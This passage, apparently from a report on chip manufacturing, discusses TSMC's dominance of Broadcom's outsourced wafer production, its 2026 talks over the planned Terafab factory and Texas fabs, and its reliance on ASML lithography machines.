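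| Production at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory | Terafab | Wafers | Talks in October 2026 |

If Broadcom is typical, customers had moved far less of their wafer production. TSMC still made about 95% of the wafers Broadcom outsourced in the first half of its 2026 fiscal year. The other 5% could include older or simpler chips, so it isn't evidence that another foundry was making TPUs. Intel and Samsung may have won some orders from other TSMC customers during the year, but not enough to leave TSMC with spare wafer capacity in December.

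The Terafab talks might not create a competitor to TSMC. Wei said TSMC was discussing whether it could use capacity at the factory and that several arrangements were possible, but TSMC would have to operate the plant. If TSMC did operate it, Terafab would add to TSMC's capacity without giving customers a second foundry to choose from. TSMC was also considering building its own fabs in Texas and had sent a team there.

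Any factory that came out of these talks would need machines from the same suppliers Wei had complained about in Phoenix. TSMC needed more of the lithography machines that ASML was already making but could not deliver fast enough. Its plans did not depend on High-NA EUV, ASML's newest type of lithography machine, which TSMC does not intend to adopt until 2030.
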